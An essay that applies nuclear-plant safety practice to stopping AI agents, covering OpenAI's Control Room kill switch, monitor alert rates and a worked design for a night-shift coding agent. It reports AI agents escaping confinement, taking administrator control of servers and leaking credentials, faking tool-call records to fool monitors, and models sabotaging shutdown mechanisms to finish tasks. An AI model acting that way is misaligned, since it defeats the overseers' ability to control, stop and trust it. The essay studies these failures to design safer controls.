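The reversal is only partial, because some protections work in the meantime without anyone reacting. OpenAI says it now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. It has also started building its networks so that breaking into one job or service doesn't by itself give an agent access to the internet or to other internal networks. A designer could credit these barriers during the half hour if they hold, though in July the agents got through the barriers then in place in about three hours.

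The deadline also sensibly puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants the agent to keep running. Under the August scheme, the on-call staff who let the June run continue would have had to show that the alert was false, but the alert was correct. The remaining weakness is that somebody still has to order the pause. If the paged staff are asleep, or each team expects another to act, nothing in the scheme as OpenAI described it in August would stop the agent at minute 30. A process engineer would want to see drills before giving the paged teams even a tenfold credit.

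### Why the monitor might wait for a person

The main argument for asking people first is that real violations are presumably rare, so most alarms from even a good detector will be false.

Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI monitors a million agent sessions and 100 contain a real violation. The first detectors flag 95 per cent of the sessions with violations and 1 per cent of the rest, which gives 95 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. The automated investigators then keep 95 per cent of the real cases and dismiss 99 per cent of the false ones, which leaves about 90 real cases and 100 false ones.

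If the first detectors could stop an agent by themselves, they would interrupt more than a hundred harmless sessions for every harmful one, and researchers would soon look for ways around them. If the investigators could stop an agent, they would interrupt about one harmless session for each harmful one, which seems a minor disruption if it prevents a break-in. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how many false alerts remain after the later stages.

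It also depends on the consequences of a false stop, and OpenAI has made the opposite choice elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that earlier evaluations hadn't caught, and OpenAI withdrew access to it. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added safeguards, including a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session before alerting the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue.

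As in a nuclear plant, the stop is automatic and a person is needed only to restart. If the user doesn't respond for three hours, the agent loses three hours of working time but does no harm while it waits. OpenAI hasn't explained why it arranged the two systems differently. One plausible reason is that pausing a single session wastes little work, while interrupting a large training run could waste the work of many machines.

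A pause can be short, though, which weakens the argument from cost. If the monitor stopped the run and staff then had 30 minutes to show that the alert was false, a false alarm would lose about half an hour of computing, plus the time needed to restart. By August OpenAI had already accepted much longer delays for safety. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

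### A permission check before the model answers

Stopping an agent quickly also requires a system that can carry out the order. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's staff had trouble even finding every job that used the model, and that on 9 November the company announced Control Room, a central service that tracks research jobs and can stop them.

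A researcher's job first registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case (the documented argument that the work is safe) and gives it an identifier. The job attaches this identifier to every request it sends to an inference engine (the model running on its chips), and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. The engine rejects the request if a person or a monitoring system has marked the job as stopped; otherwise, the model responds.

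The researcher's own code can keep running after a stop, but it gets nothing more from the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the stop doesn't rely on each job to end itself correctly. This is an advantage because researchers write their own job code, and some of it will handle a stop order badly. Control Room therefore has some of the separation from normal control that a safety instrumented system needs.

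OpenAI's Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to stop a job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI's definition of that time, which runs from when Control Room receives the instruction until the job can make no further progress. OpenAI attributes the delay to a caching layer that it needs to handle the volume of requests. Presumably the engines can reuse a recent permission for a short time instead of checking again at each request. The company is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

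If Control Room goes down, model output stops. Engineers call this failing safe, and it removes one kind of hidden failure, because nobody could run a job for months without noticing that the service was down. But a single fault in Control Room could also halt all the research that depends on it, which would be a very large spurious trip. The safer way to fail isn't always obvious either. At Fukushima, for example, condenser valves could close when battery power failed. For most research jobs, stopping output looks like the safer failure.

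The table combines OpenAI's figures from August and November. The last column uses the average rate of recorded actions at Hugging Face on 11 July, about one every 11 seconds across all the agents.

| Who orders the stop | Time to alert | Time to decide | Control Room | Total | Actions at the July rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, at their deadline | 30 min | 30 min | 35 s | 60 min 35 s | About 320 |
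| Monitor, when it issues the alert | 30 min | None | 35 s | 30 min 35 s | About 160 |
| Monitor, as soon as it surfaces the activity | None | None | 35 s | 35 s | About 3 |

The first two rows assume that OpenAI only just meets its alert target, though many alerts will surely go out faster. The clock in every row starts when the monitoring system flags something, which could be well after the harm begins. Even so, an hour would be much faster than in July, when detection alone took OpenAI more than eight days. But the agents shared Hugging Face's credentials only 26 minutes after the first disclosure. If the monitoring system had first flagged the attack at that disclosure, only the time in the last row would have been short enough to prevent this.

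OpenAI seems to be moving towards the lower rows. The Indian Express reports that the company has connected Control Room to its monitoring, which may stop a job by itself depending on the details and severity of the problem. In those cases, Control Room provides a true automatic trip. OpenAI hasn't said how it decides which alerts trigger an automatic stop, so it's unclear how many serious alerts still wait for a person. According to CIOL, the company also hasn't published independent test results, the number of jobs it has stopped this way, or how many of the stops followed false alerts.

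### What a fast switch depends on

A stop can only be as reliable as whatever orders it. Suppose the monitoring misses one violation in 10 and Control Room fails to carry out one order in 1,000. The chain then fails on about 101 of every 1,000 violations, and a perfect Control Room would only reduce that to 100. Process industry engineers would credit the whole chain with no more than the tenfold risk reduction they commonly give an alarm and an operator, however quickly Control Room acts.

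Agents must also be unable to tamper with the monitoring. Casar's letter says that investigators found agents faking records of their tool calls in July and trying to alter transcript logs. A monitor that reads only those records could fail because of the behaviour it is meant to detect, much as an alarm and a shutdown fail together when they share a sensor. Detectors that inspect the model's internal activity should be harder to fool. Casar also asked about reports that somebody had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. He wrote that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the reports. If they are true, the closest comparison is Buncefield, where nobody had fitted the switch's padlock.

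One security lesson in OpenAI's technical report on the incident is that controls should be independent of one another across prevention, detection and mitigation. Control Room is separate from the researchers' code, but it is still software in a research environment where agents twice took administrator control of a server. A year earlier, in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, then OpenAI's head of hardware, argued for building kill switches into the hardware, because relying on software safeguards means assuming that the hardware beneath them is secure and that someone can cut the power.

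Stopping a single job also has limits. Programs that the agent has already started on someone else's computer could keep running after the model stops. The July attack continued after its main coordinators had stopped, so staff would probably have needed to stop every job that shared the message board. A central register of jobs should at least make that easier.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds*, OpenAI says its customer-facing systems are more centralised and already have tools for quick shutdown. That is plausible, given how quickly Anthropic withdrew two models in June, but the report gives no stopping time for the customer-facing systems.

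### Limits that work before anyone notices

Most organisations that use AI agents run them on somebody else's model and can't inspect its internal activity. On 20 August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that build or operate agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC wants these organisations to be able to halt an agent's activity immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. The agency also wants named people responsible for each operation, real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

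"Immediately" here describes only how fast the switch works. The advice as reported gives no figure for how long people may take to notice a problem or decide to act, so an organisation could have a switch that works in a second and take two days to use it. In a safety analysis, that human step would be a credited operator action without a time limit. The NCSC had already warned in May that problems can be harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

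Other parts of the August advice work without anyone reacting. The NCSC recommends running higher-risk agents in a sandbox (an environment sealed off from other systems) and blocking every network connection by default, with a list of exceptions for the task. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the credentials it needs, which should expire soon where possible. A credential that expires after an hour stops working then even if nobody has noticed that it was stolen. These measures resemble the passive features that nuclear designers prefer most, and an organisation could adopt them without solving the problem of detection.

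Automatic stops can also fail. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in their technical controls and escape from a sandbox, and it advises against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards. It therefore recommends keeping the agent, the supporting systems and the model service separate where possible, so that one escape doesn't expose all three.

An even simpler option is not to use an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by ASD's ACSC in Australia and its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, suggests that organisations consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including eliminating tasks that have little value. Engineers would call this removing the hazard, which makes an alarm or trip unnecessary.

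OpenAI's arrangements are harder to compare with those of other laboratories. Anthropic also answered questions from Congress about its security lapses. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, says the reply didn't address how often the company's internal models had acted outside their containers in the past year, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anyone judging an automatic stop would especially need the second answer, because the systems a model can reach determine how much harm it can do before the stop takes effect. Governments are also acquiring powers to order a shutdown, though such orders would normally come long after the first minutes. The Next Web reports that the European Commission gained such a power in August and that a US bill to create one was still in committee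 in September.

### A language model running a plant beneath a safety system

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a study from Imperial College London, simulates a chemical plant with an AI operator. The plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor, then purifies the acetone in a distillation column. It has ordinary controllers, 22 alarms, five pumps with standbys, and 11 safety instrumented functions, each of which takes a specific protective action when its limit is crossed. The AI agents work above the ordinary controllers and cannot bypass the safety functions.

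Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of checking an AI agent system's commands before they reached the plant. When something breaks, statistical software detects that the plant has drifted from normal. The agent system then diagnoses the fault, looks up how the equipment is connected, makes a plan and proposes a command, such as starting a standby pump or reducing the feed. The first method checked only that the plant could execute the command. The second had a language model judge the command, and the third tried it first in a simulation of the plant. The fourth applied fixed rules about whether the evidence supported the command and whether the agent had the authority to give it. The fifth used those rules and also predicted the command's consequences.

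The researchers tested four language models with each of these checks on 20 scenarios, including pump failures, leaks, faulty sensors and combinations of up to three faults.

| Who handled the faults | Check on commands | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | – | 18 |
| GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B | Configurations with a check | 5 to 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None beyond whether the command could run | 13 |
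| Llama 3.2 3B | Fixed rules | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Language model as judge | 15 |

Without an agent, the faults cost $399,000 compared with normal running, under the study's assumed prices. The three better models recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of that, or 52 to 66 per cent. With only 20 scenarios, the gap between 13 and 15 stops could easily be chance, but the drop from 18 to between 5 and 8 is much more convincing.

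In effect, Vyas and Mercangöz gave the AI operator no credit for safety. It could try to keep the plant producing, and the safety functions would act if it failed. A good operator still reduces the demands on the safety system. If every stop were a demand on a system with a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, the 20 faults would produce 0.18 expected failures without an agent and 0.05 with the best one. These figures are less precise than they look, because the study also counts a run as a plant stop if the simulation breaks down.

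In four scenarios the condenser lost its cooling, and none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz examined could prevent a stop, however quickly an operator took it. The best result, five stops, was therefore close to the fewest that those actions could achieve.

The test conditions were more favourable than those in a real plant. The simulation that checked commands used the same equations as the simulated plant, so its predictions had no modelling error. Every scenario involved a fault, so the stop counts don't show how often an agent would disturb a plant that was running well. The models were small, and larger ones might do better. The most favourable condition was that the agents could give only the commands available to an operator and had no way to reach the safety logic. The agents at OpenAI took control of the servers around them without permission. A developer who wants the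 same assurance for an AI agent would first have to show that the agent can't reach the stop.

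## Applying the rule to AI agent deployments: a worked design and the objections

Like a nuclear designer, a company that runs AI agents could assume that nobody reacts for some time after an alert, then show that the agent can't do unacceptable harm before somebody does.

### The rule in five parts

Written out for agents, the rule would look like this:

1. The company lists the hazards of the deployment and, for each one, the time between the first harmful action and irreversible harm.
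2. Its safety argument counts on no human action until a set time after the alert.
3. The company shows that automatic measures alone bring the system to a safe state and hold it there until that time has passed. These include limits that need no alert, such as a missing permission or a blocked network connection.
4. During the window, people may add a stop but may not cancel a valid one.
5. The company justifies every exception in writing.

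Most of this design follows ONR, but the practice of timing each hazard comes from the process industry. An exception might cover a user who watches a single agent with a stop button within reach, much like ONR's crane driver.

The ban on cancelling a stop needs adapting for agents. ONR's version lasts as long as the signal that triggered the safety action. High pressure keeps showing on a gauge until someone lowers it, but a stopped agent does nothing for its monitor to flag, so the ban would end once the agent stopped. The company could instead lock the stop for the whole window, or until a second person has checked the evidence and found the alert false.

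A brief search found nobody who has proposed this rule for AI agents in this form or argued against it. Several writers have made similar suggestions. Perez observes that the safest design is sometimes for the machine to stop itself first and then call a person. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes a device that quickly shuts a system down among the risk strategies it applies to software built on language models.

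*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges the credit that companies give to human oversight. One of its counter-cases is that Google DeepMind relied on this oversight without specifying what the overseers would do. AI systems can act faster than people and produce more than people can realistically review, and the overseers may suffer from alert fatigue or believe the model's output. A nuclear regulator would recognise this as an objection to crediting operator action, although the paper doesn't specify how many minutes must pass before such action can be credited.

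### A coding agent on the night shift

In this example, a coding agent fixes bugs in an online shop overnight, with one engineer on call. It makes 20 tool calls a minute. An automatic stop takes 35 seconds, as in OpenAI's Control Room. All the other figures are invented.

If the analysis assumes the engineer does nothing for the first 30 minutes after the alert, the agent can make 600 more calls before anyone stops it. The automatic stop lets through about 12. Whether 12 is few enough depends on what the agent can do with them.

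| Hazard | Time it leaves | Calls in that time | What the company may count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the order database | None | 1 | The agent has no permission to delete |
| Exporting the customer records | 6 min | 120 | An automatic stop |
| Log files slowly filling the server's disk | 3 h | 3,600 | The engineer |

The deletion takes a single call, so even a stop that worked within a second would come after the data was gone. The agent must therefore be unable to make that call. Its credentials shouldn't allow deletion, and the backups should be in an account it can't reach. Zee News quotes the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury on a related problem in the Hugging Face attack. She thinks calls for a big off switch let the industry avoid the underlying problem, that agents have tools and credentials they don't need.

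The company has to check what the agent can reach as well as what the company gave it. In July, agents found working Hugging Face credentials that were already public. An administrator's password in an old configuration file would restore a permission the designer thought the agent lacked. If the job requires deletions, the company could delay each one or have a person approve it first, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking a person after an irreversible action only notifies them.

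The export takes six minutes. An engineer who acts 30 minutes after it starts is 24 minutes late, so the design needs an automatic stop. Since the stop takes 35 seconds, the monitor has at most 5 minutes and 25 seconds to detect the export. If detection takes one minute, the transfer ends after 95 seconds, when about 26 per cent of the records have left.

The company therefore has to decide what it counts as irreversible harm. If losing a quarter of the records is nearly as bad as losing all of them, which seems plausible for medical data, there aren't really six minutes in which to act. The designer should then treat the export like the deletion and block the connection. Otherwise the designer can gain time by limiting how fast data can leave the server, much as a larger water tank gains time in a reactor. At a tenth of the speed, the whole export would take an hour, and a stop after 95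 seconds would keep the loss under 3 per cent.

The stop also has to reach the export. Perez lists six places where somebody can halt an agent system: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. If the company stops only the model, a copying command that the agent has already issued could keep running for more than four minutes, so the stop also needs to cut the server's outside connection. The company can test this by starting an export of dummy records, triggering the stop and measuring what still gets out.

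The log files are a slower problem. The agent has changed a setting, which makes them grow until they fill the disk after three hours and the shop starts losing orders. Suppose an alert goes out after 40 minutes. The analysis credits the engineer from minute 70, 30 minutes after the alert. If clearing the disk takes 20 minutes, the work ends at minute 90, which is 90 minutes before the disk would fill. The company can credit the engineer as long as the alert goes out by minute 130.

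Stopping the agent wouldn't fix this fault, because the files keep growing without it, much as a reactor keeps producing heat after a trip. Free disk space keeps the shop safe until the engineer arrives. The alert also has to be hard to misread. Perez recounts the 2014 accident at DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas, where a toxic release killed four workers. Operators had seen high-pressure alarms but blamed them on a familiar problem with water in the vent pipes. An engineer who gets a harmless disk warning every week could easily make the same mistake.

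The rule changes the risk calculation as well. Suppose the agent tries to export the records 10 times a year, the network's list of permitted destinations fails to block 1 attempt in 100, and the monitor and stop together fail 1 time in 10. Then

10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 exports a year,

or one in 100 years. A company that also gave its engineer a tenfold credit would claim one in 1,000 years. The rule disallows that claim, because the export is over before the engineer can act.

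A good track record doesn't justify restoring credit for operator action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. That makes sense insofar as reliable agents make fewer attempts, but a rare export would still take six minutes. Even 10,000 sessions without an attempt would give the company only 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 sessions in 10,000 contain one. At 1,000 sessions a day, that is still compatible with two attempts a week.

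### No list of accidents and no obvious safe state

The example is simple because it has only three hazards. A reactor designer works from a limited set of postulated accidents, but an agent with a command line can do almost anything a programmer can.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives a formal version of this objection. Shielding, a technique that corrects an AI system's choice when it would break a safety rule, requires knowledge of how actions lead to unsafe states. The paper argues that language model agents work in environments that don't meet this requirement. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that traditional hazard analysis works well for systems that don't learn or develop new abilities, and whose failures engineers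 can trace to broken parts. AI systems may learn and develop new abilities, and they can cause harm while every part works as intended.

A company can avoid some of this by listing what it could lose instead of everything the agent might do. Barrett and colleagues use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which the analyst starts with the losses to prevent, identifies the system states that could lead to them, and then maps what controls what. The coding agent can issue too many different commands to list, but the shop has only a few things that matter, such as its customer records and its order database. The shop could work out that exporting the records would take six minutes without a theory of why the agent would do it.

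This helps only if the company knows everything the agent can reach. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, considers what a machine-learning controller would need before a nuclear plant could use it, and starts with confinement. If the controller has limited inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for its intended use, and separate backup systems can deal with the consequences if it fails. The safety claim then rests on the backup systems. Bye notes that AI engineers may talk about correct answers 94 per cent of the time (60,000 wrong answers in a million), while nuclear control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

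In July the agents escaped their confinement, so a list of hazards written beforehand would have left out Hugging Face. Barrett and colleagues also say they haven't yet fully addressed systems with several agents. The objection seems right for an open-ended agent on a poorly sealed network, and the company can't claim to have completed even the first part of the rule.

The safe state can be just as hard to define. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act never defines one. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that a rollback needs a clearly defined state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has done something irreversible.

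It isn't hard to write a workable definition of a safe state for the coding agent: none of its programs is running, its credentials no longer work, and the shop is using the last version of the code that passed its tests. An agent that negotiates with suppliers by email has no equivalent state, because the company can't unsend an offer. The company would have to limit in advance what that agent may offer.

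### Stopping halfway

Perez compares stopping an agent to what he calls the sequenced shutdown of a process plant. A running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive chemicals under control, and an abrupt halt can release them, so engineers work out the order of the shutdown in advance. Under US law, even when a court halts work because of an imminent danger, it must allow the site to shut down "in a safe and orderly manner". Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting the power.

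A stopped agent can leave scheduled tasks and half-finished changes behind. Suppose the coding agent is moving the shop's orders to a new database with 40 calls over two minutes, and the stop takes effect after call 25. Some orders are now in the old database and some in the new one, and the shop may not work with either.

Stopping a system can also remove what was keeping it safe. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The hand brakes were too weak to hold it alone, and the air brakes needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Perez uses the accident to show that regulators must consider how a halted system stays halted. The rule for agents covers this because it requires holding the safe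 state as well as reaching it.

Process plants face the same danger and still trip automatically, because their designers build the sequence into the trip. Software designers often have an easier task, since a database can treat a group of changes as a single unit and discard them all if the last one never arrives. Where that isn't possible, the stop could let the agent finish the group it is working on. In the example, the remaining 15 calls would take 45 seconds. That delay wouldn't affect the log files, but if the agent were also exporting records, it would export another eighth of them in that time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests a narrower stop, which suspends only the steps that depend on the doubtful action's output and rechecks them before they run.

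The objection is stronger where no way of stopping is safe. If an agent were balancing supply and demand on a power grid, cutting it off might do more damage than letting it run for another half hour. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. But waiting for a person doesn't remove the problem, because they will face the same choice later and with less time. So a simpler controller would have to be ready to take over from the agent automatically. If nobody can build one, that is a good reason not to put the agent in charge of the grid.

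### A hundred needless stops a day

A high-pressure trip only has to compare a reading with a limit, but a monitor that reads an agent's tool calls usually has to interpret them, because the same copy command could be a routine backup or a theft.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of them. That gives 100 needless stops a day, which a plant engineer would call spurious trips. If each agent takes 20 actions a minute round the clock, the company has about 35 agents, and each would stop needlessly about three times a day. If every stop lasts 30 minutes, the company loses 50 of its 833 daily agent-hours, or 6 per cent. Reviewing each stop for 10 minutes would take nearly 17 hours a day, so the company would need at least two full-time reviewers.

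Many companies could probably accept those costs, but the effect on the reviewers is more worrying. With one real violation a week, they will see about 700 false alarms for each real one and be tempted to release agents without looking closely. The security company Check Point has warned, according to the Finnish electronics news site ETN, that users will start to work around controls that interrupt them too readily.

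The company could, however, limit the automatic stop to actions that touch production systems or the outside network. If those make up only 1 per cent of actions, needless stops fall to one a day at the same error rate. For some hazards, the company can also use an ordinary measurement. Checking the amount of data leaving a server against a limit is no harder than checking a pressure, although an agent that copied data slowly enough could stay under the limit.

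Requiring two monitors to agree would reduce false alarms to one in 100 million actions if their errors were independent, but two language models that read the same command will often misjudge it in the same way. The pair would also miss more real violations than a single monitor would.

Check Point proposes steering most agents instead of stopping them. It wants an immediate automatic stop for an agent that an attacker has hijacked, since people can't react in time. An agent that breaks rules to finish its task is, in Check Point's view, much more common. For that agent, it proposes checking each planned action against the original task, blocking dangerous actions and offering a safe alternative. In the company's own experiments, which didn't test a commercial product, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often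 as they did without any security controls.

Steering would make false alarms less disruptive, because an agent that gets a wrong correction can carry on working. But whether an agent is hijacked or over-eager is a poor guide to when a stop is necessary, because an export takes six minutes in either case. Check Point itself describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as over-eager.

A monitor's warning may also come too late. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor caught 94.7 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. For the coding agent, 3.7 steps is 11 seconds, which is too short for the engineer to do anything useful or for the 35-second stop to work. The warning would help only if the monitor could hold the agent's next call before it runs.

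### An agent that works against its stop

A valve can stick, but Perez thinks AI agents are the first machines people have had to stop that can look for a way to keep running. He cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. They did this even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. When the researchers moved that instruction to the system prompt, which takes priority over a user's messages, most models became more likely to resist.

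The scenarios in such experiments are artificial, and models often suspect a test. Perez also cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16 per cent. This was among the lowest rates for any misbehaviour the benchmark covered, but it is still far too high for a stop that depends on the agent's cooperation. A safety analysis should therefore give no credit for an instruction telling the agent to stop when told.

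A stop outside the agent works differently. A model only produces output, and a separate program, which holds the passwords and connections, turns that output into actions. Perez points out that ordinary measures such as revoking a password will stop this program whatever the model produces. The difficulty is keeping the agent away from the systems that revoke access.

Plants have faced an intelligent opponent too. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the safety controllers, and it was discovered only because it accidentally made them fail safe, which shut the plant down. Perez describes proposals for AI chips based on a similar principle, which would stop working unless somebody regularly renewed their authorisation. An agent couldn't keep itself running on such chips just by blocking the stop signal.

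Resistance does undermine the risk calculation. In the export example, the network list and the monitor together allow one export in 100 years if they fail independently. Suppose that in 1 attempt in 1,000 the agent gains control of a server that runs both. At 10 attempts a year, this adds 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 exports a year, which doubles the risk. Another safeguard on the same server wouldn't reduce this added risk, because the agent would control it too.

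None of this is a reason to rely on the engineer instead. A person deciding whether to stop an agent depends on logs and explanations that the agent may be able to falsify, and must decide while the agent is still working. If the agent is likely to resist, the company has more reason to remove permissions beforehand instead of crediting anyone's quick reaction.

An agent can also be too obedient. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The rule lets people add a stop at any time, so the company should make sure the stop command only stops the agent. Any other command, including a restart, should require proof of who is asking.

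### When people were right and the computer was wrong

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that people should always keep some control over agents, and draw on the history of nuclear false alarms. In one case, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. Only people comparing different warning systems established that there was no attack. (Mitchell and colleagues date the incident to 1980, but the news report they cite is about a scare in 1979.)

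A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so these people must have reached the right answer well within the time a nuclear safety analysis would allow for thinking. They are a counterexample to the idea that nobody can be useful in the first minutes. The rule lets such people act early and only prevents the company from depending on them to do so.

The case also differs from most agent deployments in what an alarm could lead to. The computers' mistake was dangerous because it might have led somebody to launch, when the safe choice was to do nothing. Automatically stopping an agent usually amounts to doing nothing. The false alarm is therefore a strong argument against letting a machine start something irreversible by itself, but a much weaker argument for making a machine wait for permission before stopping an agent. The second argument would apply fully only where stopping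 is itself dangerous, as with the power grid.

People who are good at spotting false alarms may also dismiss real ones, as the operators did at La Porte. People also often fail to use a stop even when the rules require it. Perez cites a finding that pilots, who are trained and awake and have the problem in front of them, break off only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches, although procedure requires it every time.

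Another worry is that the rule would encourage companies to neglect the people it doesn't count on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents degrades the overseer, and that developers should make the overseer's attention and understanding a primary concern when designing an agent. Bye is convinced that plants will always need people, because some of the designers' assumptions will turn out to be wrong. But like Bainbridge, he asks whether people keep their skills through long periods of monitoring.

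The rule doesn't settle that question, but it gives the company some reason to care, because the company can credit the engineer with fixing the log files only if the engineer can fix them. The rule might also be fairer to the engineer. Perez adopts the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for a system without having real control over it. If the company has argued that its system is safe without anyone acting before minute 30, it will find it harder to blame the engineer for an export that finished at minute 6.

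### How long the window should be

A company could base the length of the window on a fixed convention, measurements of its staff, or the speed of the hazard.

The speed of the hazard matters most to the design, but it can't set the window. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, notes that even a reliable and independent barrier is ineffective if it acts after the irreversible consequence. The hazard therefore sets a deadline for the response but doesn't affect how fast people can respond. If a company assumed that its engineer responds in five minutes because the export takes six, every design would pass.

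Measured response times are a better source. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that evaluations of oversight measure detection, the quality and timing of the intervention, and the recovery, instead of only checking for an approval button. Suppose a company pages its engineers in surprise drills, and half of them reach a correct decision within 12 minutes. If their times are spread like those of the reactor crews who faced a condenser leak, about 15 per cent will still be undecided after 30 minutes, so a 30-minute window would be too short for this company. About 53 minutes would pass before 95 per cent had decided.

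The one well-documented case supports the same conclusion. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping runs five and a half hours after the alert, about 11 times the half hour in the nuclear rule. They were dealing with something unfamiliar, which is the sort of alert the window has to cover.

As in reactor design, a fixed time can be set before there are any staff whose responses could be measured, and a company can't shorten it by running easy drills. But regulators settled on 30 minutes for control rooms where somebody is always on duty. If a small firm has nobody on call between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, a problem could go unanswered for 64 hours, long enough for the coding agent to make 76,800 calls. The firm is in a similar position to the designer of a passive reactor that must stay safe for three days without operator action. The simplest solution might be to end every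 session automatically on Friday afternoon.

The most sensible rule is probably a 30-minute minimum, which the company lengthens if drills show that its slower responders need more time. Anyone who wants a shorter window would have to justify it as an exception. This is close to what ONR does, and it leaves open whether 30 minutes is the right number for people who supervise software.

### Where the rule fits

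The case for the rule is strongest for agents that run unattended with access to something valuable, where harm takes minutes and a stop leaves the system in a known condition. The coding agent fits this description, and an agent running laboratory equipment may fit it even better. *LAP* (2026) proposes a protocol for AI agents that run scientific instruments. Each instrument has a separate software component that holds its safety interlocks, and the research agent never gets direct access to the device. A human operator can trigger an emergency stop and issues the tokens that unlock restricted operations. Hazards that involve several instruments go to a coordinator, because a component that controls one instrument can't detect them. Engineers generally know what an oven or a centrifuge can do and how to leave it safe, so the analysis would resemble one for a small process plant.

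The case for the rule is weaker for open-ended research agents such as those that OpenAI was testing in July. The company can and should still limit each run and stop it automatically. But it can't list all the hazards, so passing the analysis would prove much less than it does for a reactor. The rule also adds little when a single action is enough to cause any of the serious harms, as with an agent that makes payments. The length of the window then hardly matters, and nearly all the protection has to come from limiting what the agent can do.

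Some deployments don't need the rule. An agent that drafts text for somebody to edit can't do much harm in half an hour, and neither can one that works on copies of files in a well-sealed sandbox. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that sandboxing makes agents much easier to oversee but isn't always possible for agents that have to act directly in the world. Where a user sits with one agent and can undo whatever it does, a written hazard analysis would probably be more trouble than the mistakes it prevented. But if the company lets the drafting agent send its own emails, perhaps by changing a single setting, it creates a hazard that leaves no time to react.
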